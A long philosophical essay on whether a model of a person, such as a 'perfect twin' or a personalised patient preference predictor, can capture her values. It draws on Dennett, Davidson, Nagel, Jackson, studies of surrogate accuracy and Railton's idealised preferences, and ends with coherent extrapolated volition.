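Interpretivism is the view that to have beliefs and desires is to be interpretable in a certain way. Daniel Dennett's version is based on prediction. An opponent can predict a chess computer's next move by ignoring the wiring and assuming that the computer wants to win and can see the obvious threats. Dennett calls this taking the intentional stance. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), he holds that if the best way to predict something's behaviour over a wide range of cases is to treat it as a rational agent with certain desires, then it has those desires. On his view, there is no further fact behind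 the behaviour about whether it really has them.

Donald Davidson imagined an interpreter who meets a speaker whose language she doesn't know at all. She has to work out what he means, believes and wants all at once, from his words, actions and surroundings. She can do this only by assuming that he is right about most things and that his preferences are mostly consistent, which Davidson calls the principle of charity. He thought a fully informed interpreter could find out everything there is to know about a speaker's beliefs, and he treated desires in much the same way.

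If either of them is right, the perfect twin provides everything an interpreter needs. Ruth's brother could ask it about a thousand hypothetical job offers, varying the salary, the distance and their father's health, and arrive at the best interpretation of her, which would capture all of her values.

He would still have to do the interpreting, because a perfect prediction isn't yet an interpretation. Dennett illustrates this with a Martian who can calculate the movement of every particle on Earth. A woman's husband phones to say he is bringing his boss home to dinner, and she asks him to pick up some wine. A human listener predicts that a car will soon arrive with two people and a bottle in it. The Martian predicts the same thing by an enormous calculation and can't understand how the human did it without one. Dennett thinks the Martian has missed a real pattern. A twin could similarly predict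 all of Ruth's answers correctly without containing any usable statement of what she cares about.

Several interpretations might also fit Ruth equally well. Charity rules out absurd ones, such as that she hates everything she pursues, but it is the kind of assumption about rationality that Armstrong and Mindermann showed to be unavoidable. Davidson accepted that some choice would remain and compared it to choosing between Fahrenheit and Celsius, which record the same temperatures in different numbers. The comparison is reassuring only if the remaining interpretations agree on everything that matters. "She stays out of love" and "she stays out of fear" describe different motives, though a perfect twin should at least help to tell them apart, because love and fear would lead her to act differently in some circumstances.

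A more basic objection is that people could have desires that never show in their behaviour. In *Mental Reality* (1994), Galen Strawson imagines the Weather Watchers, creatures rooted to the ground who hope for sunshine and dread rain but have no disposition to do anything about it. If such creatures are possible, then wanting something can't consist in behaviour that fits an interpretation. An interpretivist can reply that we understand the story only because Strawson tells us what they hope for, and that nothing in the creatures themselves would make their state a hope for sun rather than for rain. Strawson would answer that they feel disappointed when it rains. That answer depends on conscious experience, which many people suspect the perfect twin would lack.

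### The bat and the black-and-white room

In *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* (1974), Thomas Nagel observes that bats find their way mainly by sonar, a sense unlike any of ours. A zoologist could learn everything about a bat's brain and behaviour without knowing what it is like for the bat to perceive a moth. Imagination doesn't help much, because someone who pictures herself hanging upside down in an attic all day imagines what it would be like for her to live as a bat does, not what it is like for the bat. Nagel argues that this is because an experience is tied to a point of view, while science advances by describing things in ways that don't depend on any point of view.

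Frank Jackson turned a similar thought into an argument in *Epiphenomenal Qualia* (1982). He imagined Mary, a brilliant scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room, learning from a black-and-white television. She knows every physical fact about colour vision, including what happens in people's brains when they look at ripe tomatoes. When she leaves the room and sees something red, it seems obvious that she learns what seeing red is like. Since she already knew all the physical facts, Jackson concluded that some facts are not physical.

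Something similar could happen with the twin. Suppose a researcher who has never lost anyone close to her studies Ruth's perfect twin for years and can predict everything Ruth will say and do after Ruth's father dies. Then the researcher's own father dies, and she thinks, "So this is what it was like for Ruth." If she has learned something about Ruth, the twin left it out.

Laurence Nemirow and David Lewis reply that Mary gains an ability. She can now recognise, remember and imagine red, much as someone can learn to ride a bicycle without learning new facts about bicycles. On this view, the researcher can now imagine Ruth's grief, but the twin wasn't missing any information. Critics point out that people can see far finer differences between shades than they can remember or imagine. Someone looking at a particular red seems to know what it is like, although a minute later she could neither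 pick it out nor picture it. The knowledge therefore doesn't seem to be the same as the ability.

Another reply is that Mary gets a new concept for a fact she already knew. Someone who knows that a glass contains H₂O can later learn to call it water without learning a second fact about the glass. Brian Loar and others argue that seeing red gives Mary a new way of thinking about a brain state she had thought of only in scientific terms. This explains why her discovery feels new and why she could not have made it by reading. Critics ask whether the new concept picks out the state by some feature that her old concepts missed, since that feature would be a further fact. Defenders answer that the concept picks out the state directly, much as "here" picks out a place without describing it.

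Jackson later gave up his conclusion, though many philosophers still accept it. On either reply, the twin may lack an ability or a concept, but it could still contain every fact about Ruth. On Jackson's original view, it lacks a fact about what her grief is like. Even so, the perfect twin would correctly represent how much she cares about her father and what she would give up for him.

### Describing an experience by its relations

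Even the claim that no description could convey an experience is open to dispute. Nagel himself suggested at the end of his article that people might develop an "objective phenomenology", which would describe at least the structure of experiences to creatures unable to have them. Structuralists go further and hold that we can characterise an experience completely by its relations to other experiences.

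Colour is the usual example. Orange looks more like red than like blue, and purple looks like both red and blue. If people rate the similarity of many pairs of colours, a program can place the colours on a map so that the distances match the ratings, with the hues forming a rough circle. A structuralist says that seeing orange is nothing more than having the experience at orange's place on the map. If so, numbers could describe what Ruth's experiences are like, and a twin could contain those numbers.

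The difficulty is that a map may have symmetries. Suppose there are only three experiences, A, B and C, where A and B are 1 apart, B and C are 1 apart, and A and C are 2 apart. Swapping A and C leaves all the distances the same, so we can't tell from the distances which of the two someone is having. If B and C were 2 apart, and A and C 3 apart, no swap would preserve the distances, so they would be enough to identify each experience. Whether your red might look like my green depends on whether the map of colours is more like the first case or the second. Structuralists argue that it is like the second. For example, the purest yellow is much lighter than the purest blue, so people who had the two swapped would judge some similarities differently.

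That answers the puzzle about swapping, but critics doubt that relations are enough even when there is no symmetry. A spreadsheet can hold all the distances between colours and presumably sees nothing. People can also learn the structure without having all the experiences. Roger Shepard and Lynn Cooper reported in 1992 that some people with red-green colour blindness judged the similarity of colour names much as other people did, although they judged the colours themselves differently. They had evidently learned the relations from the way others talk, as a language model might. A structuralist can accept this and say that the relations determine which experience someone is having, while some further condition determines whether she is having any. This is reasonable, but it implies that a system with no experience could contain a complete description of Ruth's.

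The approach may be more useful for emotions than its critics think. Homesickness and grief may match in pleasantness and arousal, but a fuller set of relations would distinguish them, because only homesickness turns to relief on the train home. Ruth could report this relation among her experiences, and a twin could reproduce it.

### Lacking her experience and misdescribing her values

People often object that a program has never missed anyone, so it can't know what matters to Ruth. This conflates the complaint that the model doesn't have her experience with the complaint that it misdescribes what she values.

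Sharing someone's experience and describing her values correctly can each occur without the other. A woman's brother grew up in the same house and misses the same mother, so he probably shares more of her experience than anyone. Yet he thinks the evenings matter most to her, when the Sunday walk does. A solicitor who has never met her father and has no children or parents of his own might get this right after an hour of careful questions, even if he had no idea how it feels to walk beside a man who stops more often every month.

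The two complaints also call for different evidence. Ruth's brother can compare a twin's answers with hers to show that it misdescribes her values. If it predicts that she would give up the walks for another £5,000 and she turns the money down, it was wrong, at least about her choices. Tests of current twins give good grounds for this complaint, especially on questions unlike those in the data. These comparisons don't bear on whether the twin has her experience. People would still disagree about whether the perfect twin felt anything, even though it would pass every comparison.

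Still, a model may be more likely to misdescribe a person if it lacks experiences she has had. Jia and colleagues found that twins did worse in areas that depend on lived experience and self-assessment, such as social life and leisure, than in areas such as religion and political values. This could be because people's words convey too little of what those parts of life are like. It could also be because answers in those areas vary more from person to person, and the twins did worse on varied answers in general. Either way, the model would need more information about the person but would not need to have her feelings.

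Whether the twin's lack of experience is a fault depends on how it is used. A description of Ruth's love for her father is not itself love, but that does not matter to someone who wants to predict her answer or understand her reasons. It matters if the twin is supposed to keep her father company after she is gone. The twin might say everything she would have said on the telephone, but if he wants his daughter to be glad to hear his voice, a program that feels nothing could not give him that.

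## Predicting what an incapacitated patient would want

A hospital treating an unconscious patient needs to know what she would want. For that purpose, it doesn't matter much whether the source of the answer shares her feelings, so long as the answer is right. Suppose Ruth has a severe stroke a few years from now. She is in a coma and on a ventilator, and the doctors think she is unlikely to wake. She left no instructions, so they ask her brother whether to continue treatment.

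Many families have to predict what an incapacitated patient would want. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (Funer and Hempeler, 2026) reports that between a quarter and a third of adults in hospital cannot make key decisions about their treatment when those decisions have to be made. Many people never write an advance directive, a document that sets out what treatment they would want if they could no longer decide. Existing directives are often vague or don't cover what has happened.

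In many countries, the usual standard is substituted judgment, which requires Ruth's brother to make the decision she would have made, even if he would prefer a different one or thinks a different one would be better for her. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides this standard into the factual question of what the patient would have decided in these circumstances if she had been able to, and the moral claim that the right decision is the one that matches the answer. If nobody has any idea what she would have wanted, the decision is based on her best interests instead.

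### How often relatives are right

*How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) summarises 16 studies of how well relatives and other surrogates predict what a patient would want. Researchers can't ask unconscious patients, so they asked people who could still decide. Each patient said which treatments she would want in imagined situations, such as being in a coma for months after a stroke, and her surrogate separately guessed her answers. The studies covered 151 scenarios and 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs, who gave 19,526 paired responses. The surrogates were right about 68 per cent of the time.

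Surrogates chosen by patients were no more accurate than those the law would have appointed. Doctors did worse than relatives in several studies. Talking about treatment beforehand didn't improve surrogates' accuracy either. According to *I Wish I Knew*, such conversations seem only to make surrogates less likely to say they don't know.

Relatives may misjudge what a patient would want partly because they rely on their own preferences. Hammami, Abuhdeeb and colleagues (2019), in *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate’s decision-making is inadequate*, asked 90 pairs of relatives at a hospital in Saudi Arabia to rank 47 statements about the end of life by their own priorities, then guess how the other person would rank them. The guesses correlated at 0.68 with the guesser's own ranking but only 0.42 with the other person's. Adjusting for the guesser's own views lowered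 the second correlation to 0.26. Yet participants rated their confidence in deciding for their relative at an average of 3.35 out of 4.

Guessing from one's own views is reasonable when family members share values, and it probably explains some of the correct guesses. It fails when the patient differs from the rest of the family. Hammami and colleagues also asked which outcomes of treatment would be unacceptable, such as no longer recognising one's family. Siblings guessed each other's answers correctly 67 per cent of the time, married couples 55 per cent, and parents and children 35 per cent. The study had only 30 pairs of each kind, and most participants were fairly young and healthy, so the siblings' higher score is only weak evidence that Ruth's brother would guess her wishes correctly.

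Deciding for someone else can also cause lasting distress. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* (Howard, Rivlin and colleagues, 2022) cites a study in which a third of the people who made decisions for relatives in intensive care later had symptoms of post-traumatic stress. Among those who made decisions about the end of life, nearly 82 per cent did.

### Agreement beyond chance

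A figure such as 68 per cent is hard to interpret without knowing how many patients gave the same answer. Bryant, Skolarus and colleagues (2013) show why in *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*. They interviewed 200 patients in a Michigan emergency department, none of whom was there for a stroke, and the relative or friend who had come with each. The patients made four treatment choices for an imagined stroke. Their companions then answered the same questions and rated how sure they were that the patient had chosen the same. The pairs agreed 76.5 per cent of the time.

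To see how much of this agreement could be due to chance, Bryant and colleagues calculated a statistic called Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa is 1 if the pairs always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as they would by chance. The first scenario offered a choice between a drug that dissolves blood clots and no treatment. Of the 200 patients, 195 wanted the drug, as did 195 of the companions. If the researchers had paired patients and companions at random, both would have said yes in 95.06 per cent of pairs (0.975 × 0.975) and both would have said no in 0.06 per cent, for a total of about 95.1 per cent agreement. The real pairs agreed 96 per cent of the time, which gives a kappa of about 0.18.

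The table compares the companions with a rule that ignores the individual and always predicts the answer most patients gave.

| Choice | Companions' agreement with patients | Accuracy of always predicting the commonest answer | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clot-dissolving drug or no treatment | 96% | 97.5% | 0.18 |
| Drug or a procedure to remove the clot | 87% | 90.5% | 0.07 |
| Drug or a standard trial of a new treatment | 74% | 78.5% | 0.11 |
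| Drug or an adaptive trial | 49% | 58% | −0.02 |

The rule would have done better than the companions every time, although someone would first have to find out what most patients want. Despite their 96 per cent, the companions also did poorly with unusual patients. Only five patients would have refused the drug, and the companions of four of them chose it.

In the first three scenarios, kappa is low largely because most people gave the same answer, which leaves little room to do better than chance. Opinion was divided in the fourth, which involved an adaptive trial, where more patients are assigned to whichever treatment is doing better as results come in. Of the 200 patients, 116 wanted to join the trial, as did 100 of the companions. Chance would produce 50 per cent agreement, and the pairs agreed 49 per cent of the time. The companions were almost as certain as they had been about the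 first choice, averaging 7.5 out of 10 compared with 8.4.

Bryant and colleagues think kappa understates how well the companions did on the first three choices. They prefer a related statistic, AC1, which makes a smaller allowance for chance when nearly everyone gives the same answer. AC1 was 0.96 for the first choice and −0.01 for the fourth. A hospital that wants to know how often a companion's decision would match the patient's can use the unadjusted 96 per cent, and should find it reassuring. Kappa is more useful for testing whether companions know anything about this patient beyond what most people want, but the estimate is rough because there were only five refusals.

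### Predicting from other people's preferences

Since relatives add so little in some cases, a computer might do as well with data about other people. Shalowitz and colleagues tried this with a simple rule, which they took from surveys of Americans and which includes nothing about the individual patient. It predicts that a patient wants life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1 per cent chance that she will afterwards be able to reason, remember and communicate, and that she would otherwise refuse it.

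In the scenarios where the researchers could compare the rule with surrogates, the rule was right in 78.5 per cent of cases and surrogates in 78.4 per cent. The surrogates probably beat their usual 68 per cent because these scenarios were easier, involving familiar conditions such as coma. Many scenarios gave no exact odds of recovery, so the researchers had to treat pessimistic descriptions as below the threshold and optimistic ones as above it.

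In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler turned the idea into a detailed proposal for a patient preference predictor. They suggested a large survey that would ask people what treatment they would want in various situations, and record facts such as their age, sex, religion and education. A statistical model would then estimate what an incapacitated patient would want from the answers of similar people. Funer and Hempeler describe three roles that Rid and Wendler had in mind for it:

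- The prediction could be one more thing for doctors and relatives to discuss.
- It could be a weak default, which they follow unless a relative objects.
- It could be a strong default, which they follow unless there is a compelling reason to think it conflicts with the patient's values.

The accuracy a predictor needs depends on its role. A prediction only as good as a relative's guess could be useful in a discussion, especially for a patient who has no relatives. But it would be a poor reason to overrule a patient's brother who has known her all her life.

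### A model of one patient

Critics of this predictor objected that a decision about Ruth should rest on her own values, which data about women of her age and education don't contain. In response, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, including Rid and Wendler, proposed a different kind of predictor in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (2024).

The opening example is S, a married 26-year-old woman whose heart stops one morning. Doctors revive her, but six months later she is in a persistent vegetative state and depends on tube feeding. Her husband and parents strongly disagree about what she would have wanted. Data about young women might suggest that most would refuse further tube feeding, although S would not.

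The personalised predictor would be a language model fine-tuned, or trained further, on text by or about the patient. This could include her emails, blog posts and medical records, and perhaps transcripts of conversations with her doctor. While she was well, she could also answer questions about imagined illnesses or play games that made her trade one goal against another. Developers could give some sources more influence by training the model on them more times. Relatives could then ask the model what treatment she would want, how sure she would be, and how much she would want her family to decide.

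Two years later, the same group had still not completed and tested a detailed prototype. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026), they point instead to a related system that other researchers built.

### The first prototype

Georg Starke and colleagues built that system and reported it in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (*NEJM AI*, 2025). They compared several machine-learning methods using data from 1,811 people in Switzerland who had taken part in a large European survey of health and ageing. According to the podcast Code & Cure, the system predicted whether people would want doctors to try to restart their hearts. Its average accuracy was up to 70.6 per cent, with a standard deviation of 1.3 points. Its developers describe this as as good as or better than typical published estimates for surrogates.

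The result is encouraging, but the 70.6 and 68 per cent figures are hard to compare because they come from different people answering different questions. In the stroke study, surrogates were right 96 per cent of the time on one question and 49 per cent on another. How impressive 70.6 per cent is also depends on how many participants gave the most common answer.

The prototype learned from a survey of the population, so it is also only indirect evidence that a language model could learn a patient's wishes from her emails. To support that idea, Earp and colleagues cite the 85 per cent reported in the 2024 version of the interview study, and suggest that a predictor this accurate would be much better than most relatives. But that figure is a share of the rate at which people gave the same answers when retested, so it can't be compared directly with the relatives' 68 per cent. The study's questions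 also weren't about medical treatment.

### Right for someone else's reasons

The proposal attracted fifteen published responses in one journal. Several critics object that a prediction could be correct but unrelated to the patient's reasons. Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, imagines a model that has learned that people who order Chinese food and watch horror films tend to refuse life support after severe brain damage. The model might correctly predict that a patient would refuse life support, but her taste in food and films would not be a reason to withhold it.

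Earp and colleagues answer that a family can use information about what a patient would want without knowing the patient's reasons. If Grandpa would refuse treatment in a coma with less than a 25 per cent chance of full recovery, it helps to know that, even if nobody can explain why he chose that threshold. They add that relatives often don't know the patient's reasons either, which fits the finding that people's guesses about what a patient would want resemble their own views.

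They also suggest that a language model could offer reasons for people to check. For example, it might cite a 1990 email in which a man called John wrote that he would never want to be kept alive unable to communicate, as a friend's father had been after a stroke. The email would be evidence that John would refuse treatment, and his family could read it for themselves. But it would not show that the model had reached its prediction in a sensible way, because a model can produce a plausible reason that played no part in its prediction.

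The philosopher Ben Schwan asks whether a predictor should aim for what the patient would choose or what best fits her values. Earp and colleagues prefer her values. They wouldn't want a predictor to refuse a drip for an unconscious patient who had refused injections only because of a morbid fear of needles. This is sensible, but it makes the evidence on accuracy less useful. The studies compare predictions with what people say they would choose, fears included, so a predictor that disregarded the fear of needles, as Earp and colleagues want, would score worse.

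### Curated posts and changing preferences

Other critics doubt that a person's digital records show what she values. People post the version of their lives they want others to see and may keep quiet about views that would upset their friends. A model trained on Ruth's posts could learn what she wanted her colleagues to think of her rather than what she valued.

In their reply, Earp and colleagues say that developers could leave out social media and rely on interviews, questionnaires and medical records. They also cite evidence that some people express themselves more honestly online than face to face. They point out that people may perform for an audience in formal planning too, perhaps by stressing faith or family in front of relatives. But someone who fills in a directive at least knows that doctors may act on it, while someone who jokes online about pulling the plug has no reason to choose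 her words with a hospital in mind.

Even honest records go out of date. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review which found that most patients' preferences about end-of-life care are stable, but about 30 per cent change unpredictably. Illness may also change what a person values, so the wishes she had while healthy may be a poor guide to what she would want now. Earp and colleagues reply that directives and relatives' memories also become outdated, and that a model could include data from the patient's last few weeks. Those data help only if they contain something relevant. Ruth might have changed her mind about life support after visiting a friend in hospital, but written nothing that month except emails about the laboratory's budget.

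### Checking the answer

Nobody can check a prediction when it matters most, because the patient can't answer, and if the doctors stop treatment, she dies. If she recovers, the illness may have changed what she would say. Earp and colleagues accept this but reply that every other method, including asking a relative, has the same problem. They recommend testing predictors and relatives on the same imagined scenarios. Where possible, they also recommend recording the preferences of people who are about to lose the capacity to decide, and asking them again if they recover.

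This is a fair way to compare the methods, but the results may not carry over to real emergencies. Shalowitz and colleagues suspect that relatives do worse at the bedside, where they are frightened and have to take in medical facts quickly. Fear would not affect a computer's predictions, but they might still be less accurate if, for example, the real illness is unlike anything in its data.

An average score would also be a poor measure of how well a predictor handles unusual patients, such as the five in the stroke study who would have refused the drug. A useful test would therefore measure how often the predictor recognises such patients and how often it mistakes other patients for them.

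### When the relative and the software disagree

Some critics worry that relatives will defer to the predictor. A number can look more objective than a brother's impression, and he may feel he has to prove it wrong. Earp and colleagues reply that families could decline to use the predictor, that counsellors could explain its limits, and that people should remain responsible for the decision. They also think a disagreement between the predictor and a relative could be useful. It might lead a son to notice that he is asking for more treatment because he can't bear to lose his mother, when she would have wanted to stop.

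How much weight a disagreement deserves depends on how accurate each side is. Suppose a predictor is right 70 per cent of the time and Ruth's brother 68 per cent, there are only two options, and their errors are independent. Only the predictor is right in 22.4 per cent of cases (0.70 × 0.32), and only her brother is right in 20.4 per cent (0.30 × 0.68). So when they disagree, the predictor is right about 52 per cent of the time, barely better than chance. When they agree, they are right about 83 per cent of the time.

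On these assumptions, he would have no good reason to defer to the prediction, but he could take some comfort if it matched his own view. In practice, the errors probably aren't independent, since both his view and the prediction may rest on the assumption that Ruth wants what most people want. Their agreement would then be weaker evidence than it looks.

### Retrieving instead of predicting

Marchegiani argues that the personalised predictor is either unnecessary or unhelpful. If the patient's records show what she would want, her family can read them, and a model only adds noise. If they don't, the model fills the gap with patterns from its general training, so it is again predicting from other people's preferences. It may also mislead her family, because they will assume that the answer came from her own words.

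She illustrates this with Alice, who is unconscious after a car crash and would be paralysed for life if she survived. In one version, Alice told a close friend in writing a month before the crash that she could think of nothing worse than being paralysed, brain-damaged and attached to a machine. Her family would learn more from that conversation than from a model's summary of it. In another version, Alice has written nothing relevant, but the model still produces a confident answer.

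In the version that Marchegiani considers most realistic, the records conflict. Alice belonged for years to a church that regards withdrawing life support as a sin, and she often wrote in support of that view. Lately she has told a friend about her doubts, but she still repeats the old view to her family because she fears being judged. Marchegiani expects a model to reproduce the view that appears most often and miss the change. Including dates and recipients in the training text might help, but the family still couldn't trace the model's answer to particular messages.

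Marchegiani's alternative is a search tool she calls a patient preference retriever. It would search the patient's records for relevant statements, quote them exactly with their dates and sources, and sort them into those for and against treatment. The family and doctors would then decide what the statements mean. The tool would expose more of the patient's private life than a predictor would, including things the patient never meant the family to read, so Marchegiani suggests that an independent person bound by confidentiality could check the results first.

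The retriever would still involve some interpretation. In Marchegiani's example, the statements against treatment include Alice's registration as an organ donor, although many donors would want every chance of recovery first. A family might give her registration too much weight because of the heading it appears under.

The dilemma also leaves out an intermediate case, in which Ruth never mentioned life support but wrote many things that bear on it slightly, about her knees, her independence, and an aunt's last months in a nursing home. A model might combine these clues better than a tired brother could, but that is an open question. Tests of digital twins give little reason for confidence, since most twins recovered only a small part of what was specific to each person. Until someone shows that a model can combine such clues better than a relative for medical decisions, it seems safer to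 use the software to retrieve the patient's own statements.

### Helping people choose in advance

Funer and Hempeler don't oppose predictors, but they think developers should put at least as much effort into helping people make their own decisions in advance, so that fewer patients' wishes have to be guessed. Doctors should follow the patient's expressed wish if there is one, otherwise a wish they can reasonably presume, and otherwise the patient's best interests. Even a very accurate predictor would help only with presumed wishes.

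They give two reasons for putting an expressed wish first. It is better evidence, because the patient formed the preference herself. They also argue, following the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, that a patient who signs a directive is making a decision, as she would be if she consented to surgery, so people who treat the directive only as a clue to what she would choose misunderstand what she did.

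Software could make such decisions easier. It could show people what different outcomes would be like, point out contradictions in what they have written, and store the document where a hospital can find it. Predictions could help at this stage too. A program might show someone how often people like her want resuscitation, or fill in a draft directive for her to correct. Unlike an incapacitated patient, she could say if the prediction was wrong. But the prediction could also steer her, because people in a hurry tend to accept what is already on the form.

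Defenders of predictors answer that decades of campaigns for advance directives have achieved little. Earp and colleagues cite a 2021 summary of the research that found no evidence that planning ahead makes patients more likely to receive the care they want. Funer and Hempeler acknowledge the mixed record but take it as a reason to improve the tools for advance planning. Better tools might persuade more people to write directives, but some people will always put it off, and others will have an accident in their twenties, before they have thought about writing one.

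*Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2025) notes that researchers increasingly want planning to centre on conversations between patients, their relatives and their doctors. The studies of surrogates suggest that these conversations don't make relatives better at guessing what the patient would want. The conversations may still be worth having if the patient uses them to reach a decision and someone writes it down.

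### What patients and relatives would accept

Most patients seem willing to have a predictor used on their behalf. *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* (Refolo, Sacchini and colleagues, 2025) summarises a survey by Wendler and colleagues in which 1,169 people imagined losing the ability to decide after a car accident. In the survey, 78.9 per cent wanted a predictor to be part of the decision and 15.2 per cent were against it. Supporters hoped it would get them the treatment they wanted or make things easier for their families.

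Howard and colleagues interviewed 26 people who had recently made medical decisions for someone else. Of these, 21 would support using a predictor if it made surrogates more accurate. One woman, who had made decisions for her husband, compared it to a road map that would give her somewhere to start. The other five said they wouldn't use one because they had decided according to the patient's best interests. A predictor might have a role in such decisions too. *AI preference prediction beyond substituted judgement* (Weissglass, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proposes using predictions to improve them.

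The relatives wanted to keep control of the decision, including whether to use a predictor. Some feared that hospitals would use it to refuse expensive care, or that it would be biased against minorities. Howard and colleagues see a disagreement between relatives and patients, who tend to think their own preferences should determine how others decide for them. Ruth might want her brother to follow the prediction, while he thinks he should be free to ignore it. Earp and colleagues would use the predictor in that case, unless there was a good reason not to.

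Doctors seem more hesitant. Earp and colleagues describe a German survey of anaesthetists and internists, many of whom worried that they couldn't explain the software's conclusions and that it would overlook what was particular about a patient. They also thought it might save time and reduce bias.

All these people were reacting to a description, since no hospital had such a tool to show them. The relatives were also asked mainly about predictions based on similar patients. Someone who is happy for a computer to consider her age and religion may still object to it reading twenty years of her emails.

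### Three claims about a refusal

Ruth's brother might hear that patients like her usually refuse the machine, that she would probably refuse it, or that she has refused it. Each claim supports switching it off, but each needs different evidence and gives him a different reason to agree.

"Patients like her usually refuse" is a claim about a group, so it can be true whatever Ruth wants. Shalowitz and colleagues cite a survey in which 75 per cent of 1,311 American adults would not want to be kept alive in a coma with no chance of recovery, but Ruth may be in the other quarter. The figure may also depend on which group is chosen. Ruth is a scientist, a daughter and a middle-aged woman, and these groups may have different preferences.

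"She would probably refuse" is a claim about Ruth, and evidence about her can make it false while the claim about the group stays true. Suppose the survey is the only evidence at first, so the odds that she would refuse are 3:1. Then her brother finds a letter in which she asks her family never to give up on her. If people who want treatment to continue are six times as likely to write such a letter as people who would refuse, the odds of refusal fall to 1:2. The probability that she would refuse is now one third, although three-quarters of the people surveyed still would.

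"She has refused" describes something Ruth did. If she signed a directive refusing life support in a coma, her refusal would still stand even if a model had put the chance of it at 20 per cent, and the model would have been wrong. Her brother could still ask whether she understood what she was signing, whether the directive covers this coma, and whether she later withdrew it. The directive's legal force also depends on where she is. A casual message to a friend is harder to classify, because it may be strong evidence of what she wanted, but she may not have meant it as an instruction.

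The wording of a prediction can blur these differences. Marchegiani points out that a model trained on a patient's messages might produce a first-person plea, in her style, for her family to let her die. Ruth's brother would recognise her phrasing and could easily mistake a probability for a decision she had made. This would be less likely if the software gave him the estimate in neutral language, together with anything she had actually written.

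## What a person would want if fully informed

A signed directive would show Ruth's brother what she refused, but he might still wonder whether she would have refused it if she had understood her chances of recovery. People often want things because they are mistaken about them. Many philosophers and economists therefore think that a model of someone's values should represent her idealised preferences, meaning what she would want if her ignorance, errors and biases were corrected.

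*Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel, 2009) gives two examples of how actual desires can mislead. A woman desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, but they are incompatible and the marriage would be unhappy. Someone who has never tasted pineapple has no desire for it, although he would love it. Loeb (1995) observes that when people learn more and their desires change, the new desires often seem better, apparently because of the information.

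### Lonnie and the glass of milk

In *Moral Realism*, Railton (1986) turned this thought into an influential theory of what is good for a person. His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels miserable in a foreign country and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie doesn't know that he is dehydrated, and milk would make him worse because it is hard to digest. Railton imagines an improved version of him, Lonnie-Plus, who has complete and vivid knowledge of Lonnie's body, mind and circumstances and reasons without error about how to achieve his aims. Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want clear fluids, even though he knows how unpleasant Lonnie would find them.

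On this theory, a person's good is what her fully informed self would want her actual self to want, if the informed self were about to take her place. What the informed self wants for herself doesn't matter. For example, Lonnie-Plus doesn't need more information, since he already has all of it, but he may well want Lonnie to look for some. Ruth-Plus would know how the new job would turn out and how long Ruth's father will live, and Ruth's good is what Ruth-Plus, knowing this, would want Ruth to want on Friday.

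Railton thinks that facts about Lonnie's body, tastes and situation make the fluids good for him. The same facts explain the advice, which doesn't itself make the fluids good for him. These facts can also explain what happens to people. Tad, another traveller in the same condition, wants clear fluids and drinks them. He perks up while Lonnie stays listless, because Tad's wants fit his own interests better.

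Railton's theory puts no limits on what can be good for someone. He accepts that some people may, by nature, need distasteful things to flourish. He would rather call a cruel desire morally bad than insist that satisfying it could never benefit anyone. An objective list theorist would probably disagree.

David Enoch, in *Why Idealize?* (2005), asks how philosophers who base a person's good on her desires can justify correcting those desires first. People replace a watch's battery so that it will show the right time, which doesn't depend on the watch. If the time were whatever the watch showed, every reading would be right and a new battery would be pointless. Enoch argues that philosophers who correct people's desires in this way seem to treat them as evidence of a good that exists independently of those desires.

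Sobel answers that information gives people an accurate idea of what they are judging. In a careful ice-cream tasting, people might cleanse their palates between flavours and taste them in varied orders, even though a person's favourite flavour depends entirely on her own response. This answer gives a good reason to correct Ruth's false beliefs about the job. It is less clearly a reason to make her braver or kinder before asking what she wants, because that would change her character as well as her understanding of the options.

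### Coherent extrapolated volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that a powerful AI system should work out something similar for humanity as a whole. LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* gives the example of Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes and chooses box A. A friend who knows that the diamond is in box B would not help Fred by handing him box A. Fred decided to take box A, but his volition, meaning what he would choose if he knew where the diamond was, is to take box B.

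Yudkowsky would have an AI predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, had grown up together for longer and were closer to the people they wish to be. According to LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI would repeat this prediction for humanity as a whole and look for desires that people converge on.

This goes beyond Railton's theory, because it changes people's characters and shared history as well as their knowledge. Yudkowsky named several possible problems with the extrapolation. "Spread" is how unpredictable its result is, and "muddle" is contradiction among a person's wishes. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as she is now. The distance is short in Fred's case, because he would agree as soon as he saw inside the boxes. A conclusion that Ruth would reach only after centuries of thought might make no sense to her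 today.

Yudkowsky also wanted the AI to need more agreement to steer humanity towards a narrow future than to prevent something. That is a sensible safeguard, but nobody knows how much people would agree on after such a process. Before extrapolating, the AI would have to find out what people value now, and Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem shows that it can't do this from behaviour alone.

### Lives that a person can know only by living them

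Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that the whole approach is unworkable. To advise Ruth, her informed self has to know what each of her possible lives would be like. Descriptions might not be enough, for the same reason that Mary could not learn what red looks like from her black-and-white books. So she may have to live those lives, and Sobel examines two ways she might do it. The writer gwern sets out the steps in *Against utilitarianism*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong.

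If Ruth lived her possible lives one after another and remembered them all, the earlier lives would change how she experienced the later ones. In one of these lives, she never leaves town and never seriously wonders what it would be like to live elsewhere. She couldn't find out what it is like to know only that life while remembering forty others.

Alternatively, she might forget everything before each life and get all her memories back at the end. Each life would then feel as it would to Ruth, but she would still have to compare them. At 50, in the new job, she might think moving was the best thing she ever did, and at 80 she might think it was a mistake. Someone would then have to decide which judgement should count.

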